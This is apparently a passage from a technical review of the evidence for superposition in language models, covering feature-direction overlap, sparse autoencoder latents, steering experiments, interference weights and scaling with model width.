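Explained variance, automated interpretability scores and single-latent probing provide little evidence by themselves, because SAEs reach similar values on random models or with frozen directions. This weakens many reports that large dictionaries "work", but it doesn't show that trained models lack superposition, since a score that can't distinguish a fully trained SAE from one with frozen directions isn't evidence against superposition either.

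The Arabic script latent that Bricken and colleagues found is better evidence, because it responds to many different tokens and matches a definition of Arabic script that doesn't depend on the SAE. Random token vectors would not place Arabic tokens near one another except by chance, so an SAE would be unlikely to group them in one latent. The team also found that latents recur in a separately trained model, but this is weaker evidence because latents for single tokens would recur in any model.

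Individual examples aren't enough to show superposition. There would have to be more latents than dimensions, counting only latents that respond to more than a single token, match a property defined without the SAE, and reappear with other seeds. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, more than about one latent in seven would have to qualify. None of these studies has made such a count. Even if a study found enough qualifying latents, some of them could still be combinations of simpler features, and comparing against random models can't rule that out.

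## Measuring how much feature directions overlap

Token vectors and SAE latents both come as lists of directions, so their overlap is easy to calculate. This overlap is relevant to the third of the five claims, that feature directions overlap. Directions that outnumber dimensions must overlap, so the measurement is useful for showing whether the overlap differs from what would arise without any learning.

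### Two reference values

Researchers measure overlap by computing the cosine similarity of every pair of feature directions, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They then compare these values with those of random directions and with the smallest overlap that geometry allows.

In a random direction of length 1 in m dimensions, each entry is typically about 1/√m in size. The dot product of two such directions, which equals their cosine, is the sum of m products with a typical size of 1/m and random signs. The products partly cancel, so their sum is typically about √m × 1/m, or 1/√m. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the typical cosine is 0.0361.

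The second reference value is the Welch bound, which the token-counting argument relied on. Among n directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), which is 0.0358 for GPT-2 small's 50,257 token vectors.

The two values are nearly equal, although one describes a typical pair and the other the worst pair. This follows from the lower bound of n(n − m)/m that Shi and colleagues give for the sum of all squared cosines, counting each pair twice. Dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs and taking the square root gives the Welch formula again. So 0.0358 is also the smallest possible root-mean-square cosine, and random vectors come within 1% of it. Training can't make GPT-2's token vectors noticeably closer to right angles, on average, than random vectors are.

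Training could still improve the worst pairs. For example, five directions that form a pentagon in a plane have cosines of 0.31 and −0.81. Their root mean square is 0.61, the Welch bound for five directions in two dimensions, but the worst pair overlaps by 0.81. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) generated sets of random directions and then adjusted directions by gradient descent to reduce the largest overlap. The table applies the resulting formulas to 50,257 directions in 768 dimensions.

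| | Random directions | Optimised directions | Theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square cosine | 0.0361 | | 0.0358 |
| Largest cosine, ignoring sign | about 0.21 | about 0.08 | 0.0358 |

The value of 0.08 is an extrapolation, because the optimised sets in 768 dimensions had at most 8,000 directions.

When there are only slightly more directions than dimensions, random vectors overlap noticeably more than the minimum possible. For 1,000 directions in 768 dimensions, random vectors typically overlap by 0.036, while the minimum is 0.017. A root-mean-square cosine near 0.017 would therefore be good evidence that training had spread the directions out.

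### Small cosines without learning

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so a histogram of cosines close to zero is not by itself a sign that a model has learned to pack its features efficiently. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) relies on this near-orthogonality to recover how often features occur from cosine similarities.

If GPT-2 small's token vectors were random, about 99.4% of their 1.26 billion pairs would have cosines between −0.1 and 0.1. About 7 million pairs would fall outside this range, and practically none would exceed 0.3. Even a million pairs with cosines near 0.03 are therefore not evidence that training affected the vectors, but a single pair at 0.5 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

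### Token vectors in trained models

Guha compared the token vectors of dozens of open models. Most of the distributions are narrow, centred near zero, and similar to those of the random vectors that training starts from. Training shifts them slightly to the right and gives them a longer right tail.

For each of 45 models, Guha reports the average cosine plus two standard deviations. With random directions this would be 2/√m, which makes it possible to compare the two:

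| Model | Dimensions | Random directions | Measured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.040 | 0.055 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.031 | 0.065 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 0.042 | 0.351 | 8.4 |

In 31 of the 45 models, the measured overlap between token vectors is below 0.1 but 1.4 to 4.5 times the random value. On a scale from −1 to 1, the distributions look random, but they are clearly wider than the random reference or shifted from it. Training has increased the overlap.

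Guha concludes nearly the opposite, that training packs token vectors more tightly than chance allows, but the comparison behind this claim gives no evidence of learned packing. The argument starts from the measured value of 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B. According to the formula for random directions, only about 277 of them fit into 4,096 dimensions if no pair may overlap by more than this value, yet the model has 32,000 tokens. But the formula limits the worst pair, whereas only most pairs of trained vectors stay below 0.0645. Measured in the same way as the trained vectors, 32,000 random directions would give 0.031, about half the trained value.

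The right tail is more informative. Guha finds that much of it consists of variants of the same word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", which cluster around a common form. Some tokens are the nearest neighbour of ten or more others. Related words with different spellings, such as "cat" and "dog", overlap less, and Guha suggests that each points partly in a common direction for something like "animal". If so, the overlap comes from composition, because the vectors share a component.

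The other 14 models, including Gemma 2 2B, have values above 0.2, and their average cosine is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all of them use the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, although a few models with low values do too. Guha concludes that the 14 models don't use superposition for their token vectors, since vectors that all point in similar directions can't be told apart.

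However, a high average cosine may come from a single component that all the vectors share. Suppose each token vector is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and its own random vector of length 4, at right angles to the shared one. Every token vector then has length 5, and any two have a cosine of about 9/25, or 0.36. Subtracting the shared vector leaves the random vectors, which are as close to right angles with each other as random directions are. Subtracting the average token vector before computing the cosines would test whether the 14 models are like this.

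### Directions learned by sparse autoencoders

An SAE's directions are estimates, so their overlap depends on how the SAE was trained as well as on the model. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) varied the overlap by training an SAE further on mathematics problems with a penalty on the squared cosines between its directions, using four penalty strengths, including zero. The SAE had 65,536 latents for the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. They then froze the directions and adapted the language model to work with the SAE in place.

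Miller and colleagues found the most overlap in the SAE without a penalty, and the overlap fell each time they increased the penalty. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, didn't change significantly. They conclude that features don't become orthogonal unless training forces them to.

This comparison is only between SAEs, so a random reference is needed to judge whether the unpenalised SAE overlaps more than chance would predict. The measurements used random samples of 1,024 active latents, which form 523,776 pairs. For random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the squared cosines of that many pairs would add up to about 227. The sum could also be zero, because 1,024 directions can all be at right angles in 2,304 dimensions, even though the whole dictionary can't. The result shows that Gemma can adapt to directions that overlap less and still solve these problems, but it isn't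 a measure of how much Gemma's original features overlap, because both the SAE and the model changed.

SAE latents can also overlap when the model's feature directions don't. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows this with four artificial features at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered their directions. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE mixed the two. The same would happen with the features "starts with S" and "the word short". The sparsity penalty is lower if one latent activates for "short" than if two do, so the SAE adds the direction for "starts with S" to the latent for "short". If it adds the whole direction, the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71 instead of 0.

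The number of active latents has a similar effect. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs with too few or too many active latents mixed correlated features, and the average absolute cosine between the latents' directions was lowest when the number was correct. The paper proposes using this average as a guide for choosing the number. Because two SAEs trained on the same activations can give different amounts of overlap, using that overlap to judge superposition requires caution.

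A penalty on overlap would remove some of these errors, but it could also push apart directions that really overlap. *C²R* (2026) argues that penalising all overlap uniformly can destroy rare features, and instead proposes a penalty based on how latents activate across inputs.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared the directions of two GPT-2 SAEs, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. Many latents in the larger SAE had a close match in the smaller one, and among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, those with more similar directions also had more similar activations (R² of 0.87). Two latents in a single SAE with a cosine of 0.9 may therefore be two versions of one feature, in which case counting them as two overlapping features would exaggerate superposition.

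Cosines near −1 are ambiguous as well. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes pairs of latents that are active on a large share of tokens and point in almost exactly opposite directions. Such a pair could represent two separate features that share a dimension, like A and B in the earlier one-dimensional example. It could also represent one quantity that takes positive and negative values, since an SAE whose activations can't be negative needs two latents to cover both. Checking whether the two latents have related meanings can help distinguish these cases.

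### Related features share directions

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) found that how much two features overlap in Llama and Qwen models depends on how the features are related. If features overlapped only because the model had run out of room, unrelated features would overlap about as much as related ones. The researchers built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. For each axis, they chose ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted the activations for the negative word from those for the positive one, and averaged the differences.

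In a survey, 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on the same scales. For every scale, the words' positions along the model's axis correlated with the human ratings, with correlations ranging from above 0.3 to above 0.8. The cosines between the axes also predicted which scales correlated in the survey. For example, if people who rate things as beautiful also tend to rate them as soft, the axes for those two scales should point in similar directions.

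They then measured how much of the variation among the axes falls into a few dimensions. If the axes were at right angles, each dimension would account for 1/32 of the variation, and the first three together for 9.4%. Random directions would give only slightly more. The first three dimensions accounted for over 45% in Llama 3.2 3B and over 33% in Llama 3.1 70B. The first dimension corresponded closely to good versus bad, as it did in the survey.

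This is strong evidence that the overlap is structured, but it doesn't support superposition, because even the smaller model has 3,072 dimensions, enough to keep 32 axes at right angles. The axes probably overlap because they have something in common, such as a component for good versus bad. The choice of words may contribute too. Suppose "beauty" and "softness" have directions at right angles, but the positive words for both axes are also more pleasant than the negative ones. If each estimated axis contains its own direction and an equal amount of "pleasant", the two estimates have a cosine of 0.5.

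Prieto and colleagues offer a reason why a network with fewer dimensions than features might also align related features. Their word autoencoders, in which "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas", placed the twelve months in a circle. The circle follows the correlations between months, since January occurs with February and December more often than with August. In a text that mentions every month, the months' contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so the network doesn't wrongly output that word. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no month's direction was at right angles to all the others.

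When "Beatles" was the only word present, the network reconstructed it with an R² near zero. In real text, the R² was above 0.5 because the directions for the band members' surnames overlapped with the direction for "Beatles". Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles". When related words appeared without it, the ReLU and a negative constant suppressed the false signal.

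The networks had both useful overlap and overlap that they had to filter out. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed a linear recovery test with a threshold of 0.5, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. Because these networks were trained only to reconstruct lists of words, the proportions may be very different in a language model.

Structured cosines can appear without superposition. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the relative positions of pairs of US cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. The network represented the 1,000 cities by their coordinates, and linear probes predicted the coordinates of cities held out of the probes' training with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when only the coordinate directions were kept, which make up less than a tenth of the dimensions. Cosines between the city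 vectors would show a great deal of overlap, but the network represents two quantities rather than 1,000 separate features.

Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two cases by checking whether the pattern matches how often the items occur together. The pattern for the months does match. In the city data, each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated.

### Directions for writing and reading

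The cosines so far compare the directions along which features are written into the activations. But as the "cat" and "happy" example showed, interference depends on the overlap between one feature's reading direction and another's writing direction.

Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case. Start with nearly orthogonal directions c₁, c₂ and so on, one for each feature, and two further directions a and b that are nearly orthogonal to all of them and to each other. Write feature i along cᵢ + 3a and read it along cᵢ + 3b. If we treat the starting directions as exactly orthogonal, the results are:

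| Comparison | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Writing directions of two features | 0.9 | 9 |
| Reading directions of two features | 0.9 | 9 |
| Writing and reading directions of the same feature | 0.1 | 1 |
| Reading direction of one feature, writing direction of another | 0 | 0 |

The features look almost indistinguishable by their writing directions alone, but a linear readout recovers each one without interference because the reading directions are orthogonal to the shared vector a. The shared part of the token vectors in the 14 high-overlap models could be harmless for the same reason.

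This arrangement makes readings more sensitive to noise, because the reading vectors have to be longer. Here their length is √10, or about 3.2, so random noise in the activations affects each reading 3.2 times as much as it would with a vector of length 1. Garg and colleagues prove that such arrangements become impossible as the lengths approach 1 and the permitted error approaches zero. Each feature's reading and writing directions then have to be the same, and those of different features have to be nearly orthogonal. Reading vectors in a model have no fixed length, so it is unclear how far this limit applies to models.

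SAEs represent both directions explicitly, in their encoder weights and decoder directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) therefore treats each latent as a pair of vectors, and reports that the two are closely aligned in Gemma 2's SAEs. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found weaker alignment in SAEs trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages. The average cosine was 0.57, close to the median in Nanda's replication.

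In the SAEs for text embeddings, the latents whose directions overlapped most with another latent's also had encoder vectors that were least similar to their own decoder vectors. This fits the tilted encoder weights that Bricken and colleagues saw. For such latents, the cosines between decoder directions overstate how much one latent interferes with reading another.

A better measurement for an SAE is to take the dot product of each encoder vector with every decoder direction and divide by its dot product with its own latent's decoder direction. This estimates interference in the SAE's encoder before the ReLU or threshold removes small values. The language model's neurons and attention heads instead read the residual stream with their own weights, which may combine several features or point in different directions from the encoder vectors.

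## Testing whether overlap changes what the model does

Cosines between feature directions show where interference is possible, but not whether it happens. In the construction by Garg and colleagues, features with nearly identical writing directions can still be read perfectly because their reading directions avoid the shared part. Superposition predicts that real models can't always avoid interference, so changing one feature should disturb unrelated features that share its dimensions. Testing this requires editing a model's activations while it runs.

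### From overlap to disturbance

If features interfere as the definition of superposition describes, pushing feature B should raise the reading of feature A in proportion to the overlap between their directions. The test therefore compares pairs that overlap with pairs that barely do:

1. Estimate the directions of many features, usually with an SAE, and describe what each feature responds to.
2. Choose a pair, A and B, with unrelated descriptions and overlapping directions.
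3. Take text in which A could plausibly come next, and change the activation of B.
4. Measure the shift in A, or in the probabilities of the next tokens associated with A.
5. Repeat with an equally unrelated pair whose directions don't overlap, with a random direction, and with A's own direction, which should have the largest effect.

A further control would be useful, because pushing along any direction that has a cosine of 0.4 with A's direction moves the activations towards A, whether or not that direction represents a feature. One can make an artificial direction with this cosine by adding 0.4 times A's direction to 0.92 times a random direction at right angles to it. If pushing along the artificial direction raises A as much as pushing along B's direction does, the experiment shows that A's direction affects the output but provides no evidence about B.

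### Steering with unrelated latents

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, using public SAEs with 32,768 latents. A language model described each latent, and a text-embedding model measured how similar the descriptions were. The researchers sampled 180 target latents in Pythia and 480 in GPT-2 small. For each target, they picked latents whose descriptions were unlike the target's and sorted them into five groups by their cosine with the target, from below 0.1 to above 0.4.

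They repeated the selection with four similarity cutoffs, from 0.40 to 0.15. The loosest cutoff excludes very few pairs of latents. In one Pythia layer that they present as representative, about 90% of all pairs have a similarity below 0.40, and only 14% have a similarity below 0.15.

For each target, a language model wrote three unfinished sentences that the target's strongest token could complete. Gong and colleagues then pushed the activations along the other latent's direction and measured whether the predicted next tokens became more similar to the target's tokens. The effect grew with the cosine at every cutoff, and a regression that controlled for how similar the descriptions were gave the same result. They didn't test artificial directions with the same cosines.

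The effect was about a hundred times smaller in GPT-2 small than in Pythia. Excluding targets that didn't respond even to a push along their own direction narrowed the gap to about tenfold. In one example from Pythia, pushing a latent for surnames raised the probability that the model would continue "In the next week, we will go to" with "Berlin" by 2.5 percentage points and with "London" by 1.2 points.

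A second experiment fits the explanation less well. Instead of the SAE's directions, Gong and colleagues used directions calculated from the tokens that activate each latent most strongly. These had about ten times the effect, but it hardly depended on the cosine. The direction from the target's own tokens was also less effective than the directions from the tokens of the supposedly interfering latents. If overlap with the target caused the effect, the target's own direction should have worked best. They suggest that these directions don't follow the overlap that the SAE defines.

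### Pairs that may be related after all

Surnames and places may be related, since both are capitalised names and many surnames are also place names. Another example from GPT-2 small pairs a latent for "positive or negative event outcomes" with a target latent for expressions of sadness. Pushing the first latent made the model more likely to continue "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly" with "grateful", "blessed" and "excited", and less likely to continue it with "bad" or "guilty". These two latents are clearly related, and the output moved away from sadness. A measure that credits tokens for resembling the target's tokens may still count this shift as a success if the model gives words for different emotions similar vectors.

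Gong and colleagues searched systematically for hidden links between latents. They collected 459,229 pairs that appeared in both small models with a cosine above 0.4 and a description similarity below 0.2, and asked two language models whether the latents in each pair were related. At least one of the two found a plausible link in 27.7% of the pairs, but this figure is rough because they agreed only somewhat more often than chance. Some links came from spelling, such as a latent for playing cards paired with one for studies by an economist named Card.

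In a stricter test, a language model compared two pairs with closely matched description similarity, one with a cosine above 0.4 and one with a cosine below 0.1, and judged which pair was more closely related. It chose the overlapping pair in 64.3% of 3,800 comparisons (95% confidence interval 62.8% to 65.8%). A rate of 50% would mean that overlap carried no extra information about meaning. Gong and colleagues argue that this modest preference supports their filter, but it also shows that overlapping pairs are more related than the filter can detect. Part of the steering effect may therefore come from shared meaning, which would fit the finding that Llama's overlapping axes reflect how people relate concepts.

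### Strong pushes and imperfect latents

Gong and colleagues tried pushes of various strengths in both directions and kept the best result for each sentence. Choosing the best of many results gives a positive average even when a push has no systematic effect, so only the difference from the random baseline is informative. Strong pushes can also produce activations that never occur in ordinary text, and the model's response to those may not reflect how its features normally interact.

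Their experiments on single neurons suggest that this matters. They counted how many groups of related latents were strongly connected to each neuron, and changing a neuron with more connections generally had a larger effect on the output. But for a few neurons connected to more than 500 groups, amplifying the activation had a very large effect, while silencing it had less effect than silencing neurons with fewer connections. If 500 features depended on one neuron, silencing it should disturb many of them. Amplification may instead have had a large effect because it multiplied the activation by up to 20, pushing it far beyond its usual values.

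Side effects on unrelated tasks are also hard to interpret. Gong and colleagues took 174 directions that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predict place names, reduced their strength to a quarter, and tested the model on 500 questions from HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage. Accuracy was 77.2% without steering. It fell with 149 of the directions and rose with 25, for an average drop of 2.77%. Interference could explain this drop, but so could the general disruption from adding any vector of that length. The two can't be separated without random vectors of the same length for comparison.

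Errors in the SAE can create a steering effect even if the model's own features don't overlap. In the absorption example, the latent for "short" also contained the direction for "starts with S", so steering with it would make the model behave as though a word started with S. A partial check is to repeat the experiment with SAEs trained from other seeds, or with directions that don't come from an SAE. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that SAE features change with the size and settings of the dictionary.

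### Transfer to larger models

Gong and colleagues also tested whether overlaps found in the two small models predict the behaviour of larger ones. For each of eight kinds of words, including locations, numbers and colours, they collected tokens that activate latents overlapping with that kind in the small models. They put these tokens before unfinished sentences and counted how often words of the target kind were among a larger model's 30 most likely predictions. As a baseline, they used tokens that didn't activate any overlapping latent.

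| Model | Kinds of words (of 8) with a significant gain over the baseline | Kinds of words with a result below the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-2 small | 5 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 4 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 | 1 |

The significant gains in the three larger models were between 1.3 and 6.0 percentage points. For locations in the 70B model, for example, the rate rose from 24.5% to 28.2%. More overlap didn't always mean a larger effect. For numbers, tokens from the low-overlap group did better than those from the high-overlap group in two of the three larger models. There was no significant gain for colours in any model.

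Oddly, the effect was less consistent in the small models, where the overlaps came from, than in the larger ones. If the tokens worked by activating overlapping directions, they should work best in the model where those directions overlap. Tokens from overlapping latents may differ from the baseline tokens in other ways, such as how common they are or the kind of text they appear in. The overlap label is also very broad. For locations in Pythia, about 35,600 of the 48,900 tokens that Gong and colleagues sorted activated at least one latent they counted as overlapping.

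Steering the activations of Llama 8B and Gemma 9B gave stronger results, with success rates above 95% for some kinds of words. But Gong and colleagues tuned the steering strength for this experiment and did not report a success rate for random directions. The transfer results are good evidence that models share some associations between tokens, but weak evidence that the associations come from features sharing dimensions, because models trained on similar text could learn the same associations without superposition.

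### Reducing the overlap

A more direct test is to reduce the overlap and see whether edits become cleaner. Miller and colleagues did this with the SAEs that they trained to have less overlap. They also derived how much disturbance to expect. Pushing feature j by an amount δ changes the reading of feature k by δ times the cosine between them, so the squared changes in all the other readings add up to

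δ² Σ cos²(j, k), summed over every k other than j.

If features are read along their own directions and the values of the active ones are independent with an average of zero, the expected squared gap between the intended and actual output probabilities is on average at most

½ ‖A‖² (d − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²).

d is the number of features, μ the average squared cosine between two of them, K the number active at once, σ² the variance of their values, and ‖A‖ the most the step from features to output can amplify a change. The bound grows with the overlap, the number of active features and the square of the push. In a small numerical example, the actual gap was well below the bound, so the bound doesn't predict the size of the disturbance.

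As with GPT-2 small's token vectors, even an ideal arrangement of the whole dictionary would overlap only slightly less than random directions, with an average sum of squared cosines per latent of about 27.4 instead of 28.4. A penalty can reduce overlap by more than this only if the latents would otherwise overlap more than random directions, or if the SAE stops using some of its latents. The SAE with the strongest penalty had only about two thirds as many active latents as the one without a penalty.

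Miller and colleagues tested the edits on 30 school maths problems about men, using 12 latents they had found for men's first names. They switched off the latent for the name in the problem and switched on the latent for another, which gave 3,960 edited problems. The original name almost always disappeared from the answer. The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest one, a statistically significant difference. This share increased each time the penalty was raised, and the same experiment on Llama 3.2 1B gave a similar pattern. For five animals, the share rose only from 90.6% to 93.4%. Answers about locations often didn't mention the new location, probably because it didn't matter for the calculation.

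They also measured side effects in two ways. Text preservation is the share of the original answer's tokens that appear in the same order in the edited answer, so higher is better. Latent disturbance measures how much the mix of active latents changed, so lower is better. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Edited concept | Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
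| First names | Text preservation | 0.763 (0.756–0.771) | 0.773 (0.766–0.779) |
| First names | Latent disturbance | 0.222 (0.219–0.225) | 0.214 (0.211–0.217) |
| Animals | Text preservation | 0.761 (0.741–0.774) | 0.819 (0.803–0.835) |
| Animals | Latent disturbance | 0.259 (0.248–0.272) | 0.246 (0.234–0.259) |
| Locations | Text preservation | 0.898 (0.879–0.914) | 0.894 (0.879–0.905) |
| Locations | Latent disturbance | 0.236 (0.202–0.269) | 0.182 (0.167–0.198) |

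The intervals are clearly separate for text preservation with animals, and barely separate for latent disturbance with names and locations. They overlap in the other three comparisons. The paper's text reports a significant gain in text preservation for locations, but its tables show the gain for animals and none for locations.

The results with weaker penalties are a bigger problem for the explanation. With first names, both weaker penalties reduced the overlap, but text preservation fell from its level with no penalty to 0.746 and 0.730, and latent disturbance rose to 0.254 and 0.235. If overlap were the main cause of the side effects, each reduction in overlap should have reduced them. The smaller number of active latents may explain some of the improvement at the strongest setting.

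Maths accuracy hardly changed in the name experiment, but Miller and colleagues note that this is little evidence about interference, because a person's name doesn't affect the answer. The experiment provides moderate evidence that less overlap makes it easier to insert a concept, but it doesn't measure interference in the original model, because they adapted Gemma to each SAE.

### Interference weights

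Steering changes a model's activations artificially, but interference should also leave traces in the model's weights, which can be examined using ordinary text. When one feature writes into the residual stream and a later one reads from it, the strength of their connection, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the writing and reading directions. When many features share a few dimensions, most of these dot products can't be zero, so features are connected even where the connection has no use.

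Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied such connections in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), and asked readers to treat its claims with low confidence. They trained a small network to copy 100 sparse features through 20 dimensions. Ideally, each feature would connect only to its own copy, but with so few dimensions, many other connections had to be nonzero.

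Two proposed tests distinguish these interference weights from useful ones. One is to compare each weight with the weight the network would have learned if it had had enough dimensions. The other is to remove the weight and see whether the loss rises, which it does if the weight is useful. Training a second network from another random seed also separates the two kinds to some extent, because only the useful weights agreed between the networks.

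A weight's size alone doesn't reliably show whether it is useful or interfering. In a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, the two kinds of weights had similar sizes. Removing weights one at a time is reliable, but it is impractical in a large model, where ten million features would have about 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues therefore tested signs that take less computation to measure, such as how often a connection has any effect and how large its average effect is.

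Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) then looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. The model has one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its direct path from the current token to the next-token scores contains about 16.8 million virtual weights, which all pass through the 256 dimensions. The tokens at both ends of this path are known, so analyzing it doesn't require an SAE, and imperfect latents can't explain the result.

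When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only worsen the predictions it affects. The harm is small because other parts of the model outweigh its effect. On average, it affects the output about a thousand times less than the most effective weights from the same token.

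This is the most direct evidence so far of a harmful connection in a trained language model, but its cause is less certain. The training loss was still falling when training stopped, so more training might have reduced the weight. A table of 16.8 million numbers that passes through 256 dimensions will also contain errors if the tokens are combinations of fewer properties, such as capitalisation and word endings. The example shows that the narrow residual stream harms the model, whether or not each token counts as a separate feature.

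The experimenters also measured how weights throughout the model affected its output, after replacing its MLP with a learned dictionary of 4,096 latents. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, compared with 2.9 million weights in the original. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, from a training loss of roughly 3.3. The weights with the largest effects were almost all helpful, and in each part of the model the largest helpful effect was at least ten times the largest harmful one. Weights with moderate effects were a mix of helpful and harmful.

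Ordinary networks also tolerate the removal of most of their weights, so having many removable weights is not specific to superposition. The model also remained dense in this basis. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights had a positive average effect on performance, which corresponds to well over 100 million weights. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

For a large model, there is only indirect evidence. The Transformer Circuits Thread study cites an earlier finding that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku had no effect over millions of tokens, because the two features they connect were never active together. Anthropic's researchers had suggested that these were interference weights, but hadn't measured their effect on the loss. Weights that have no effect would be compatible with superposition, but they wouldn't be evidence that it disturbs the model.

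## Changing the model's width, size or architecture

Besides steering a trained model, researchers can test for superposition by training models that are wider or whose architecture discourages features from sharing neurons. If features overlap because a model has too few dimensions, a wider model should show less overlap. If sharing neurons lets a model represent more features, an architecture that discourages sharing should make the model worse at predicting text.

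When directions far outnumber dimensions, the smallest possible average squared cosine between pairs of them is close to 1/m, where m is the model's width, so doubling the width roughly halves it. The Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters have widths from 512 to 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With one vector per token, the minimum falls from 0.0019 at the smallest width to 0.00022 at the largest, a factor of 8.6.

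Random vectors follow almost the same law, so matching it doesn't show that training arranged the vectors. A departure from the law would be more informative. The vectors for "cat" and "Cat" probably have a high cosine because the words mean nearly the same thing, and extra dimensions create no pressure to lower it. If such related pairs added a constant 0.001 to the average squared cosine, the average would fall by a factor of only 2.4 over the same range of widths.

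Once features far outnumber dimensions, their number has little effect on the average squared cosine given by the formula. A model eight times as wide could hold eight times as many features, and the average squared cosine would still fall about eightfold. Features in a wider model can therefore overlap less even if there are just as many per dimension.

### Weak and strong superposition

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses this geometry to explain why language models improve so regularly with size. The part of the loss that depends on size follows a power law, so each doubling of model size removes about the same proportion of it.

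Liu and colleagues started with a toy network like the ones that first demonstrated superposition. It compresses up to 10,240 artificial features into m dimensions and rebuilds them with a ReLU. Each feature has its own probability of being present and, when present, a value between 0 and 2. To control superposition without changing the data, they modified weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights a little at every step. With ordinary decay, the network kept vectors for roughly the m most frequent features and dropped the others. With a reversed rule that pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, the network represented all the features with overlapping vectors. They call these outcomes weak and strong superposition, respectively.

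Under weak superposition, the loss comes from features that the network ignores, so it depends on how common those features are. Suppose the frequency of the feature at rank i falls as 1/i^α, with α greater than 1 and far more features than dimensions. If the model's width is m, the combined frequency of all features beyond rank m is then proportional to m^(1−α). With α = 1.5, doubling the width lowers the loss by about 30%. If the frequencies don't follow a power law, the loss doesn't either.

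Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference between features. When feature j is active, it adds an error to the reading of feature i proportional to the dot product of their vectors, and the loss depends on the square of that error. The squared overlaps fall as 1/m, where m is the model's width, so the loss should too, almost regardless of how often each feature occurs. Liu and colleagues fitted the exponent of this decline in networks with 10,240 features. They found 1.01 ± 0.05 when feature frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly.

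Only about m²/2 vectors can keep their overlaps as small as 1/√m, so when there are more features than that, the network packs the rarer ones closer together. If frequencies fall steeply with rank (α above about 1.5), these rare features dominate the loss, and the law's exponent rises to roughly 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues observed this rule in their experiments and explain it only in part.

At the same width, the networks with more superposition had a lower loss. Training also arranged the vectors of the more frequent features better than chance. The cosines between these vectors were mostly much more uniform in size than those between random vectors, except when a few features were far more common than the rest. One would want to see these results in a language model, but the toy network has no layers that process the features and doesn't predict text.

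### The output matrices of four model families

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They used the output matrix, which holds one vector per token and turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token. They scaled each vector to length 1 and averaged the squared cosines over all pairs.

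The averages roughly followed 1/m. The data were noisy, and Liu and colleagues didn't fit a line to them, so they have no measured exponent for the overlap itself.

They conclude that the models are in strong superposition, because there are far more tokens than dimensions and every token's vector has a length well above zero. This is a good test in the toy network, where dropped features end up with vectors close to zero. It is much weaker for an output matrix, because a matrix of random numbers would also pass, and its squared cosines would also follow 1/m. Comparing the spread of the cosines with that of random vectors could reveal learned packing, but the paper does this only for the toy networks.

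Guha measured the overlap between token vectors with a different statistic, and one pair of models contradicts the prediction. Llama 2 70B has twice as many dimensions as Llama 2 7B, but its token vectors overlap about 1.5 times as much. Both models have the same 32,000 tokens, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the greater overlap in the wider model.

### Fitting the loss

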